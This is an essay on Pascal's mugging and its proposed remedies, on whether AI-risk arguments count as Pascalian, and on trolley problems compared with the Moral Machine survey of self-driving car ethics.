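Bounding the utility function is the simplest defence against the mugger. If no number of happy days can be worth more to Pascal than 10 million ordinary ones, the expected value of the mugger's offer is at most 10⁷ ÷ 10¹⁶, or a billionth of a day, however large the promise. For an AI, a bound also guarantees that de Blanc's sums converge.

This answer suits Bostrom's version better than Yudkowsky's. It is fairly plausible that each additional year of your own life would eventually matter less to you, but harder to believe that another death matters less because many people have already died. A bounded response to the original threat also requires a limit to how bad things can get, and Beckstead and Thomas are especially doubtful that there is one. The designer also has to choose the limit. If it is too low, the AI will be almost indifferent between a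 large disaster and a much larger one, but if it is as high as 10²⁰ happy days, Bostrom's mugger can still get the wallet.

Another response is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. But one can divide any outcome into more specific ones. Ten happy years could go in a huge number of slightly different ways, each extremely improbable, so the rule could require ignoring even a 50% chance of ten happy years. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by arranging the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. The repaired rule gives sensible answers about the ten years, but it is still timid and has all the problems of other timid rules.

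Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, thinks low probability is the wrong reason for ignoring the mugger. He imagines a warlord withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In exchange for your pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would pay her, but he would not pay a man who promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic, even if the two offers had the same expected value. Snow in Los Angeles would only be unusual weather, whereas real magic would force him to abandon his best understanding of the world. He proposes that we may ignore such "outlandish" possibilities.

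This explains many people's reactions better than a simple cut-off does. But physicists disagree about the basic laws of nature, and a possibility that is ordinary under one serious theory can be outlandish under another. Kaczmarek therefore counts a possibility as outlandish only if it requires theories you consider very unlikely. This brings back a probability cut-off, but for theories instead of outcomes, and an AI designer would still have to decide where to set it.

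### Rival muggers

A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay would make the deaths more likely rather than less. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) develop this question into a version of the many-gods objection. Some other magician might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for keeping his wallet. The mugger has drawn Pascal's attention to one remote possibility and away from others that would balance it. Once Pascal notices the others, he has no reason to expect more from paying than from refusing.

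Hiller and Hasan don't ignore all small probabilities. A short drive has only a slight chance of making climate change noticeably worse, but an even smaller chance of making it better, so they still count the risk.

Yudkowsky objects that the possibilities would have to cancel exactly. Suppose that paying has a chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people and a chance of killing them, and that the two probabilities differ by only 1 in 10⁵⁰. Multiplied by 3↑↑↑3, that difference still outweighs everything else. The mugger's promise is also evidence, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it left the two probabilities equal.

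Hiller and Hasan reply that the promise may count against the mugger, since someone with such powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet. That is plausible, but tiny probabilities would still determine the decision. They would favour refusing for now, and a mugger with a better explanation could change that. A human who has no idea which possibility is likelier can reasonably treat them as equally likely, but an AI that calculates a probability from the length of each program will almost always find a difference. The rival muggers are therefore a better answer for Pascal than for the AI in Yudkowsky's post.

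### Hanson's penalty and the hole in the sky

Pascal could also say that larger promises are less likely to be true. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, he chooses a formula that gives a promise of x happy days a probability below 1 in x million, so no single promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger responds that for every offer of x days, his boss has 2ˣ colleagues silently making Pascal the same offer, which makes the total value infinite again. Pascal could choose a steeper formula, but he admits his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

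Robin Hanson suggested an independent reason, which Yudkowsky discusses in *Pascal's Muggle*. If one person's choice decides the fate of N people, very few of those people can be in that person's position. Before looking at any evidence, you should therefore give yourself a chance of only about 1 in N of being the one who decides. The expected number of lives at stake is then

(1 ÷ N) × N = 1

whatever N is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

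Yudkowsky objects that this "leverage penalty" can prevent any evidence you could receive from changing your mind. He imagines that the mugger promises to save a googolplex of people, then tears open the sky and appears there in front of a control panel, surrounded by blue fire. You still tell him that he is lying. You would need more than a googol bits of evidence to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, but a brain that takes in a million bits a second receives only about 3 × 10¹⁵ in a century. You would also have to reject a simple theory of dark energy that fitted all the data if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex. Yudkowsky calls someone who reasons like this a Pascal's Muggle.

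He then found that the penalty might not be so bad in practice. Suppose that the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. The probability that he is honest rises from 1/N to about 10⁹/N, so the expected number of lives saved is

(10⁹ ÷ N) × N = 1,000,000,000

Paying the five dollars is now the right choice, although you are still virtually certain that the mugger is lying. This is an improvement, because the decision depends on how strong his evidence is rather than on how many people he mentions. But Yudkowsky was uneasy about paying the mugger while assigning such a tiny probability to his story. If the sky really opened, Yudkowsky would conclude that his own original probability had been a mistake.

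The mugger replies that if you would believe him after seeing the sky open, your probability for his story can't be as low as 1 in N now. Yudkowsky answers that the mugger has to show him the evidence and can't just ask him to imagine it. He admits that this is inconsistent by strict standards of probability, but thinks it is acceptable for a reasoner with too little computing power to foresee everything its assumptions imply.

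The leverage penalty alone also doesn't make the sums converge. A promise to save N people contributes one expected life, a promise to save N + 1 contributes another, and so on forever. Yudkowsky therefore combined it with the Solomonoff penalty for complexity. This is the most useful of the four answers for an AI designer, because it gives a definite rule and a reason for it. But it still relies on the AI recognising that its prior was wrong, without specifying how, and Yudkowsky called the problem "wide-open".

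### What the change of setting gained and lost

Bostrom's dialogue made the problem much easier to understand and showed that it does not depend on Solomonoff induction. Anyone who maximises expected utility, puts no limit on value and is willing to name a probability can be in Pascal's position. Later philosophers showed that giving up expected utility isn't enough to escape the problem. These results also matter for AI design, because they apply to any rule for ranking options, whether a person or an AI follows it.

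De Blanc's agent has trouble even if nobody speaks to it. A reader who knows only the dialogue could easily miss this and think that Pascal's mistake was talking to the mugger. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he had not made this point clear in his original post. He also regretted inventing the name, because people had begun applying it to any charitable appeal with very high stakes.

The dialogue also leaves out the difference between a person and a program. Philosophers can treat their reluctance to pay as evidence against a theory, but the AI that worried Yudkowsky would have only the theory to guide it. In Russell's (2022) *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him after the robbery to allow for the possibility that he is mistaken about his expected utilities.

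Today's language models differ from both Pascal and the AI of 2007. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), the rule of maximising expected value appears in the prompt as written guidance. One example compares paying 50, with an expected value of −50, to a 20% chance of losing 300, with an expected value of −60, and recommends paying. A model that followed this rule without exception could have the same trouble with a stranger who promised enough. But unlike Yudkowsky's imagined AI, it has also learned from a great deal of human writing about strangers who make impossible promises, so it may have some basis for doubting the result.

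## Pascal's mugging as a charge against work on AI risk

Many people who work on AI safety think that advanced AI could cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. They often add that such a disaster would also prevent the existence of everyone who might have lived later. Critics call this argument a Pascal's mugging, meaning an appeal to enormous stakes to get people to act on a probability too small to bother with. The charge is especially awkward for Yudkowsky, who invented the name and has spent much of his career warning about AI.

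### How the name became an accusation

Yudkowsky objected to a similar charge in 2009, in a post called *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. He had said that if humanity could have an infinite future, losing it would outweigh any finite mistake, and somebody asked whether that was a form of Pascal's wager. People asked the same about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Yudkowsky answered that the wager's flaws are its tiny probability and the possibility of rival gods, not its large payoff. He thought people noticed a large payoff and assumed the probability was tiny. One reader replied that an advocate who promises a thousand extra years of life without estimating the probability has invited the question.

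Some people did argue as the critics described. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that he had met numerous people who thought charities working against extinction must be the best ones, because saving humanity is so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. Karnofsky presented Pascal's mugging as the absurd conclusion of such reasoning.

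His own objection was to taking any rough estimate at face value. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. If a beer has v real reviews with an average of R, its score is

v ÷ (v + 10) × R + 10 ÷ (v + 10) × 3.66

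Three five-star reviews produce a score of 3.97, and a hundred produce 4.88.

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out a version for charities. Suppose experience tells you that the value of your actions follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone now estimates that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of X. You should average the two figures, weighting each by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared). The adjusted value is

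X ÷ (X² + 1)

A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the mugger does worse the more he promises. If the error on the claim of 10 were only 1, the claim would still be worth 5.

This result depends on the bell curve, which gives almost no probability to an action being a thousand times better than usual before anyone has looked at the evidence. The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that the mugger's case needs a different distribution. The adjustment would be smaller with one that gave extreme values more probability. Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than the formula. He later wrote that it counts against charities that rely on the size of the stakes and have no strong argument that their work will help, but that it doesn't rule out charities that try to prevent extinction.

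Others used the name more loosely. *Probability* (2013), a repost from the blog Unenumerated, warns against "Pascal's scams", meaning movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with huge consequences. Its example is a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion, which is ten trillion times the probability that Pascal assigns to the mugger's promise in Bostrom's story.

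This looser use made Yudkowsky regret the name in 2013. He complained in *Pascal's Muggle* that people now used it for "an emotional feeling of being mugged" when they heard a high-stakes charitable appeal, "regardless of whether it's supposed to have a low probability". He did not think the observable universe, with its roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, was big enough to cause the problem he had originally described.

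The complaint did not settle the matter. In 2014, XiXiDu (2014), in *What do you mean by Pascal's mugging?*, asked LessWrong readers to classify four claims:

- Atoms might matter morally, and there are a great many of them.
- Cooling something to nearly absolute zero might destroy the world.
- Genetically modified crops might ruin the global environment.
- Saying "abracadabra" gives 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated humanities a wonderful future.

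One reader counted all four as Pascal's muggings, and another counted all but the crops. According to the most popular reply, none qualified, because in a true case the payoff has to grow as the probability shrinks, so that the case can never be improbable enough to ignore. XiXiDu thought the four had other things in common, such as little direct evidence and probability estimates that varied wildly between well-informed people. Those complaints are reasonable, but they are about evidence and would also apply to a claim with modest stakes.

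### Balfour's pint of beer

The strongest philosophical version of the charge is Dylan Balfour's dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, in which a stranger approaches a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint. This Pascal also maximises expected utility, sets no limit on value and cares about everyone equally. The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everybody, that the brewery also makes the only vaccine, and that its electricity supplier will cut it off unless it sells one more £2 pint. Pascal gives the plague a probability of 1 in a billion, and the story about the brewery 1 in a million if the plague is real. The stranger has brought published research on the long-term future, with an estimate that ten quadrillion people could still live on Earth.

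10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10 lives

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway, which reduces the figure to 0.1 lives. The stranger counts a life as 20,000 days, so 0.1 lives is still 2,000 days (the dialogue mistakenly gives 200), and Pascal therefore buys the pint.

The stranger then warns Pascal that he will face the same problem in every choice from now on. If he drives to one shop, he might crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. If he drives to the other, he will support a business whose bright orange packaging might one day put a politician in a reckless mood. Pascal hopes that such stories cancel out. The stranger replies that they won't cancel exactly, as Yudkowsky said of rival muggers, so the slightest difference decides where Pascal should buy his groceries.

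This dialogue is more troubling than Bostrom's because nobody has magic powers and the stakes come from work that advocates of preventing extinction cite. It is a serious problem for anyone who counts the far future at full value and acts on every probability, however small. But the pitch is about a plague, and Pascal's 1 in a quadrillion comes from multiplying the probabilities of two absurd stories. The dialogue doesn't show that the chances in AI safety are close to that small.

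### Three probabilities

The two sides are often talking about different probabilities: that a catastrophe happens, that everyone's combined work prevents it, or that one person's contribution does. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10%, that the whole effort removes a hundredth of that risk, and that 10,000 people contribute equally. The whole effort then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and each person's share of that is 1 in 10 million.

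Catastrophe happens: 0.1

The whole effort averts it: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

One person averts it: 0.001 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0000001

Each contributor to work on AI risk has about a 1 in 10 million chance of making the difference. For comparison, Lewis (2022), in *Most\*, small probabilities aren't pascalian*, puts the chance of casting the deciding vote in an election between 1/n and 10/n, where n is the number of voters, depending on how close the election is.

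| | Probability |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe happens | 1 in 10 |
| The whole effort averts it | 1 in 1,000 |
| One of 10,000 contributors averts it | 1 in 10 million |
| One vote decides an election with 100 million voters | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| The pint in Balfour's dialogue saves humanity | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| Bostrom's mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10¹⁶ |

On these numbers, a contributor's chance of making a difference is similar to that of a voter, whom few people would consider a victim of Pascal's mugging. It is a billion times the probability Pascal assigned to the mugger keeping his promise.

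Lewis suggests that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when a probability is at least 1 in a million, since people routinely guard against risks that small. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flying hours, and pilots still practise for it. The contributor's 1 in 10 million falls below that threshold, but so would almost any sensible precaution if it were divided into small enough parts. Looking both ways before crossing a road prevents a good deal of harm over a lifetime but very little at any one crossing. Lewis therefore lets an effort pass if it meets the threshold under any reasonable division, and the whole effort's 1 in 1,000 does so easily.

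The example also works without counting future generations. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing it saves 800 lives in expectation. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. That spending would save at least 80,000 lives in expectation, at a cost of at most $12,500 each, which is an unremarkable price for saving a life.

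The charge becomes more plausible if the effort achieves much less. If it removes only a millionth of the risk, each contributor's chance falls to 1 in 100 billion, which saves an expected 0.08 of a life, counting only people alive today. Few people would devote a career to that without also counting the quadrillions who might live later, and anyone who counts them at full value has to answer the problem raised by Balfour's stranger.

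### Whether a high risk answers the charge

The charge is still common in public argument. In a 2025 Hacker News discussion of *Pascal's Scams* (2012), a user found it funny that the people who invented the term "Pascal's mugging" had later "Pascal's-Mugged half the world". In 2026 the writer Cory Doctorow described hearing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio insist at several events that the mere possibility of dangerous superhuman AI made it irresponsible not to act, which struck Doctorow as a version of Pascal's wager. But by Doctorow's own account, Bengio was very certain that superhuman AI was coming soon, so he was hardly asking anyone to act on a tiny probability.

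Advocates usually answer that the probability of disaster is not tiny. *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?*, an entry in a list of common questions, says that they generally consider disaster plausible and perhaps probable. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan reports asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade. They gave figures like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. None of them gave a chance of 1 in a sextillion and then appealed to the size of the future.

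These figures show what advocates believe, but they are a poor guide to the risk itself. Brennan points out that people who become convinced that AI will kill everyone tend to get jobs trying to stop it, while those who aren't convinced work on other things. Brennan's own guess is about 1%. In an online debate about such estimates, one participant put the risk of extinction from any cause over the next ten years at 1 in 10 million. Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* says that distinguished scientists disagree enormously about superintelligent AI, with Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton among the worried. But even 1% is far too high to be Pascalian. The blog post *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* suggests that people tend to use the label when a conclusion would require them to change their lives, even if the risk is around 10%.

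But all of these estimates are for the first of the three probabilities. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, uses a story to show why a high first probability doesn't answer the charge. At the end of time, God will toss a coin and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. You say this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, and he replies that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%. This reply is unconvincing because the chance that handing over your wallet makes any difference is still minute.

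Thornley is right about the logic, and a person deciding whether to work on AI safety should consider their own chance of helping. One commenter replied that the argument is usually about what governments or society should do. A high risk is then a better answer to the charge of Pascal's mugging, because society plausibly can reduce it, and Thornley accepted this. Another commenter imagined a vast number of people who could each slightly improve everyone's odds of avoiding hell by giving up a wallet. If each refuses because their own wallet hardly matters, everyone may go to hell because nobody gave one up. The voting comparison relies on the same point.

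Thornley thinks an individual's chance is high enough, partly because each of his readers is at most about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak evidence, because millions of other people are equally close, and many of them want different things. A reader reminded him that work on AI safety might cause a catastrophe. Many people in the field think some of its respected projects increase the risk, though they disagree about which ones. If the contributor in the example also had a 1 in 11 million chance of causing the disaster, about nine-tenths of the benefit would disappear.

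### Whether the numbers have any support

In a December 2025 essay, the philosopher David Thorstad criticised defenders of work on the long-term future for giving strong claims a probability of about 1% without much evidence, then relying on the size of the future to make the expected value large. His main example is the claim that humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period. In the versions that support the largest estimates, the risk is very high now, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a billion years.

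The argument from an enormous future depends heavily on the claim that the danger will soon pass. If the risk stayed at 10% in every century, a civilisation that survived this one could expect to survive only about nine more (0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9), far short of the ten million centuries in a billion years. So a high estimate of the risk makes preventing a catastrophe more urgent but, unless the danger soon passes, it also makes the future that could be saved much smaller. Balfour's Pascal used the same consideration to reduce the value of his pint.

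Thorstad argues that the default probability for such a claim should be tiny. One can invent countless detailed stories about the far future, including one in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. Most of these stories exclude each other, so they can't all have a 1% chance of being true. Richard Chappell, a philosopher Thorstad had criticised, replied that he had only been explaining how expected value works. If there is a 1% chance that the stakes are astronomical, the expected stakes are astronomical, even if there is a 99% chance that they are modest. He also denied that only his side has to supply arguments when people start from different probabilities.

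Chappell's arithmetic is right, and a sceptic who merely thinks the claim unlikely has not refuted the case. But, as Thorstad points out, the arithmetic gives no reason to choose a probability of 1% over one in a trillion. His objection is strongest against arguments that rely on quadrillions of future people. It does not affect the example of 800 present lives, although one could also ask for evidence for the 10% and the one-hundredth used there.

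In *Error adjusted expected value* (2011), Chappell welcomed Karnofsky's post because he had always been suspicious of treating a guess that some futuristic technology will destroy the world like a well-established chance of an asteroid strike. Commenting on Lewis's essay in 2022, he proposed that a probability is Pascalian only if it is both extremely small and poorly grounded. If astronomers had good statistical models that gave a new tracking programme a 1 in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, we should take the number at face value. But a number that someone has more or less made up could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and Karnofsky's adjustment would then shrink it to almost nothing.

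This distinction explains why asteroid defence seems sensible and the mugger doesn't, even when the probabilities are similar. It is less comforting for someone considering a career in AI safety. Another commenter on *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* said that airlines have base rates and many trials, whereas an estimate of what a year of AI safety research achieves might multiply five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five were ten times too high, the true figure would be 100,000 times lower, and the contributor's 1 in 10 million would become 1 in a trillion.

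### What the label adds

A critic can make most of these objections without mentioning Pascal, for example by arguing that a catastrophe is unlikely, that nobody knows how to prevent one, or that the future is smaller than advocates assume. Evidence could support or undermine each of these claims, but calling an argument "Pascal's mugging" adds none, and the word "mugging" also suggests that the other person is a swindler. In the 2014 thread, one participant defended the name as a convenient term for a common error, like "slippery slope". Another replied that he had never seen it advance a discussion.

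The charge does apply to one real mistake, which is treating the stakes as so large that the probability no longer matters. One can check for this by asking an advocate what they would recommend if the probability were a million times lower. The people Karnofsky met, who would have accepted any imaginable chance of success, would apparently recommend the same thing, but Yudkowsky would not. In *Pascal's Muggle* he rejects choosing projects by multiplying tiny probabilities by large impacts, because a world facing several serious dangers should offer something with a better chance of working. He accepts that one more dollar adds very little to the probability of success, as long as the whole project has a reasonable chance.

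Doctorow's real disagreement with Bengio is also about probability. He doesn't think current techniques will lead to intelligence at all, and if he is right, there is little reason to fear that they will produce a superhuman AI. The comparison with Pascal is not evidence for his view.

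## The trolley problem as a survey of what machines should do

When people discuss the ethics of AI, "the trolley problem" usually means the question of whom a machine should kill if it can't save everyone. Philippa Foot, who described the first trolley case in 1967, thought the choice in that case was easy. She wanted to know why trading one life for five seems right there and appalling in another case.

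### Foot's driver and judge

Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) examines a principle that Catholic writers used in arguments about abortion. According to this doctrine, you may sometimes cause a harm you foresee but don't aim at, even if it would be wrong to aim at the same harm as an end or a means. Foot tested the doctrine on cases about adults, so disagreements about the status of the fetus didn't affect the verdicts.

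In one case, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. In the other case, a mob holds five hostages and demands the culprit for a crime. A judge doesn't know who did it and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot thought we would say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most of us would be horrified by what the judge does. She asked why the argument for steering towards the one man doesn't also justify framing the innocent man.

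According to the doctrine of double effect, the cases differ because the judge needs the innocent man to die and the driver doesn't need the man on the track to die. If that man survived by clinging to the tunnel wall, the driver would not jump down and kill him with a crowbar. Foot had once found this conclusive, but by 1967 she preferred another explanation, that we have negative duties not to injure people and positive duties to help them, and the negative ones are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible, whereas the judge would have to injure one man in order to help five.

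Foot tested the explanations with a case where they lead to different conclusions. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but doing so will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. His death helps no one and is only a side effect, so the doctrine does not forbid making the gas. Making it still seems wrong, and Foot's distinction between injuring and helping explains why.

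### Thomson's bystander and footbridge

Judith Jarvis Thomson coined the phrase "the trolley problem" in a 1976 paper that added a version with a footbridge over the track, according to Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020). Her paper *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985) used Foot's method to argue against Foot's answer.

In Thomson's bystander case, the driver has fainted and a passer-by can throw a switch that sends the trolley towards the one man. If the bystander does nothing, he injures nobody but fails to help the five. By Foot's distinction he is in the judge's position, yet Thomson thought he may throw the switch. In the footbridge case, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a fat man off a bridge into its path. Everybody Thomson asked said this would be wrong.

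| Case | Usual verdict | Double effect | Foot's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver steers towards one man | Permissible | Allows it | Allow it |
| Judge frames an innocent man | Wrong | Forbids it | Count against it |
| Hospital makes the gas | Wrong | Allows it | Count against it |
| Bystander throws the switch | Permissible | Allows it | Count against it |
| You push the man off the footbridge | Wrong | Forbids it | Count against it |

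Thomson used a variant of the problem to challenge the idea that the last two rows can be explained by the wrongness of using a person as a means. In her variant, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would reach the five from behind if the one man's body didn't stop it. The bystander therefore needs the man to be there, but Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference.

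Thomson proposed that the bystander may turn the trolley because he makes something that already threatens five people threaten one instead, by means that don't in themselves violate anyone's rights. Turning the trolley would not wrong the man on the side track if it happened to miss him, but shoving a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. She admitted that it was not clear to her why there should be an exemption for redirecting threats.

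Foot and Thomson treated the verdicts much as a scientist treats measurements. They kept the five and the one anonymous and the number of deaths fixed, and varied only how the deaths came about. Elizabeth Anscombe disputed one verdict in a reply published in the same issue of the journal as Foot's paper. She argued that a doctor with a scarce drug need not use it to save five patients instead of one, because none of the five could complain that the doctor had wronged them. She was objecting to a piece of evidence, and nobody proposed to settle the objection by a vote.

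### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, researchers at MIT and elsewhere launched a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, with one outcome if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. They clicked on an outcome to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and over 2.3 million participants.

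Each session consisted of 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 came from about 26 million possibilities, with two for each of six contrasts: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The site also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate how much each factor mattered, averaged over all the others.

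Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, so when users had to choose between the two, they spared the young about three times in four. They had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over the homeless.

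The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one includes Latin America and France. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for women and a weaker preference for humans over pets. People in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more.

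These are interesting findings about people, but they don't address Foot's question of why two cases with the same death toll deserve different verdicts. Users judge one dilemma at a time and never have to explain such a difference. The victims now have an age, a job and a body shape. The survey treats the verdicts as its result, whereas Foot used them as evidence about principles.

Awad and colleagues noted that a German government commission had ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age, and they did not think policymakers had to side with the public against the commission. They warned that their self-selected sample did not settle what societies want. But they hoped that communities would decide what is right and then "make sure that machines, unlike humans, unerringly follow these moral preferences".

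### From votes to a decision rule

Some of the same researchers had already designed a way to do that. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors to the site, or about 14 each. From each person's choices, they estimated a weight for every feature of an outcome, such as the number of people spared and their ages. They averaged the weights over all the voters, and the car would choose the outcome with the highest total:

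score = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + ...

For example, if the average weights were 1 for each person spared and an extra 0.5 for each child, sparing two adults would score 2 and sparing one child 1.5. The weights are averaged in advance because a car in an emergency has no time to run a million models. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the highest-scoring outcome is also an acceptable winner under most common voting rules. They meant the system only for emergencies in which every technical solution has failed and the law doesn't determine the choice.

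A rule like this cannot reproduce Foot's pair of verdicts. In both of her cases, somebody has to act to save five people, and one person dies as a result, so the driver and the judge get the same scores whatever weights the voters choose. Under any rule that has the driver steer the tram towards the one man, the judge should also frame the innocent man. This hardly matters for a car, which will never face the judge's choice, but it matters a great deal if the votes are supposed to be a foundation for machine ethics in general, because the features describe who dies and leave out most of how they die.

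Averaging also treats minorities worse than one might expect. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023), a population consists of two groups, each with its own weights. One can picture each set of weights as an arrow, with the average lying somewhere between them. The minority's share of the disputes it wins is the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups. Suppose the minority is 30% of the population and the arrows are at right angles, so that the groups agree on half of all dilemmas:

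angle from the majority to the average = arctan(0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 23°

share of disputes won by the minority = 23 ÷ 90 ≈ 26%

If the groups agree on only a sixth of dilemmas, the minority wins about one dispute in eight by the same calculation. Feffer and colleagues also found that if the groups can misreport their preferences, the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome of the kind they studied. Letting a randomly chosen voter decide each case would remove the incentive to misreport, but few people would want a car to make decisions that way.

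### Uncertainty and ordinary driving

Philosophers had doubted the comparison with self-driving cars before the results came out. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) identified three differences. A group of people programs a car in advance, while the bystander in a trolley case decides alone and on the spot. Trolley cases set aside moral and legal responsibility, which matter a great deal after a real crash. They also have certain outcomes, but a car has to act on estimates of risk.

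Foot herself wrote that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would die. She set that uncertainty aside because she wanted to know whether aiming at a death matters in itself, and assuming certainty makes her comparison cleaner. Awad and colleagues made the same assumption to keep their project manageable, and conceded that it was technologically unrealistic. The assumption is a much bigger problem for them because their results are meant to inform the design of cars, which can't be sure that the figure ahead is a child or that hitting her would be fatal.

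Himmelreich's *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) adds that the assumptions of a trolley case are in tension, given what cars can do. The car must have too little control to avoid a fatal crash but enough to choose its victim. He would rather examine ordinary situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with poor visibility or turning across oncoming traffic. He also thinks these situations need a political answer, since people who disagree about morality still have to share the roads. In the Justice Everywhere interview *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, he described the debate's main topic as "the trolley problem – or whatever this debate thinks the trolley problem is".

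In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue that cars constantly distribute risk between road users, even in regular traffic. Suppose a fleet of cars overtakes cyclists 10 million times a day. If the cars pass close to the cyclist, each pass has a 4 in a billion chance of killing the cyclist and a 1 in a billion chance of killing someone in an oncoming car. If they pass further out, the chances are 1 in a billion for the cyclist and 3 in a billion for someone in an oncoming car.

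| | Cyclists killed a year | People in oncoming cars killed a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 14.6 | 3.7 | 18.3 |
| Pass further out | 3.7 | 11.0 | 14.6 |

Although the numbers are invented, engineers do have to make this choice. By setting the distance, an engineer decides roughly how many people die and which group most of them belong to, even though no car ever faces a dilemma like those on the website.

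Awad and colleagues answered the charge that their dilemmas are rare by arguing that we need to agree in advance how to resolve them, however seldom they occur. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address the objection about risk. An engineer who knows that most people would spare a child over a pensioner still doesn't know how much extra risk a pensioner should bear to make a child slightly safer.

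### Preferences that people disown

Users of the Moral Machine had to choose which of two groups to save. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020), some participants faced a similar forced choice, while others could also say that cars should treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might well have shown a racial bias, but that would not mean the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

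The Moral Machine team replied that the wording favoured equality, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't. One could equally describe the third as killing children and old people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a version that did mention killing, and 92.6% of respondents still wanted cars to ignore gender, although support for ignoring some other features fell considerably.

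The researchers also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who, after the dilemmas, had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter. The middle position meant that a factor shouldn't matter at all. Strong preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally remained, but users who had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas now said that status should make no difference. This change is more striking because the sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which probably pulled the answers towards those choices.

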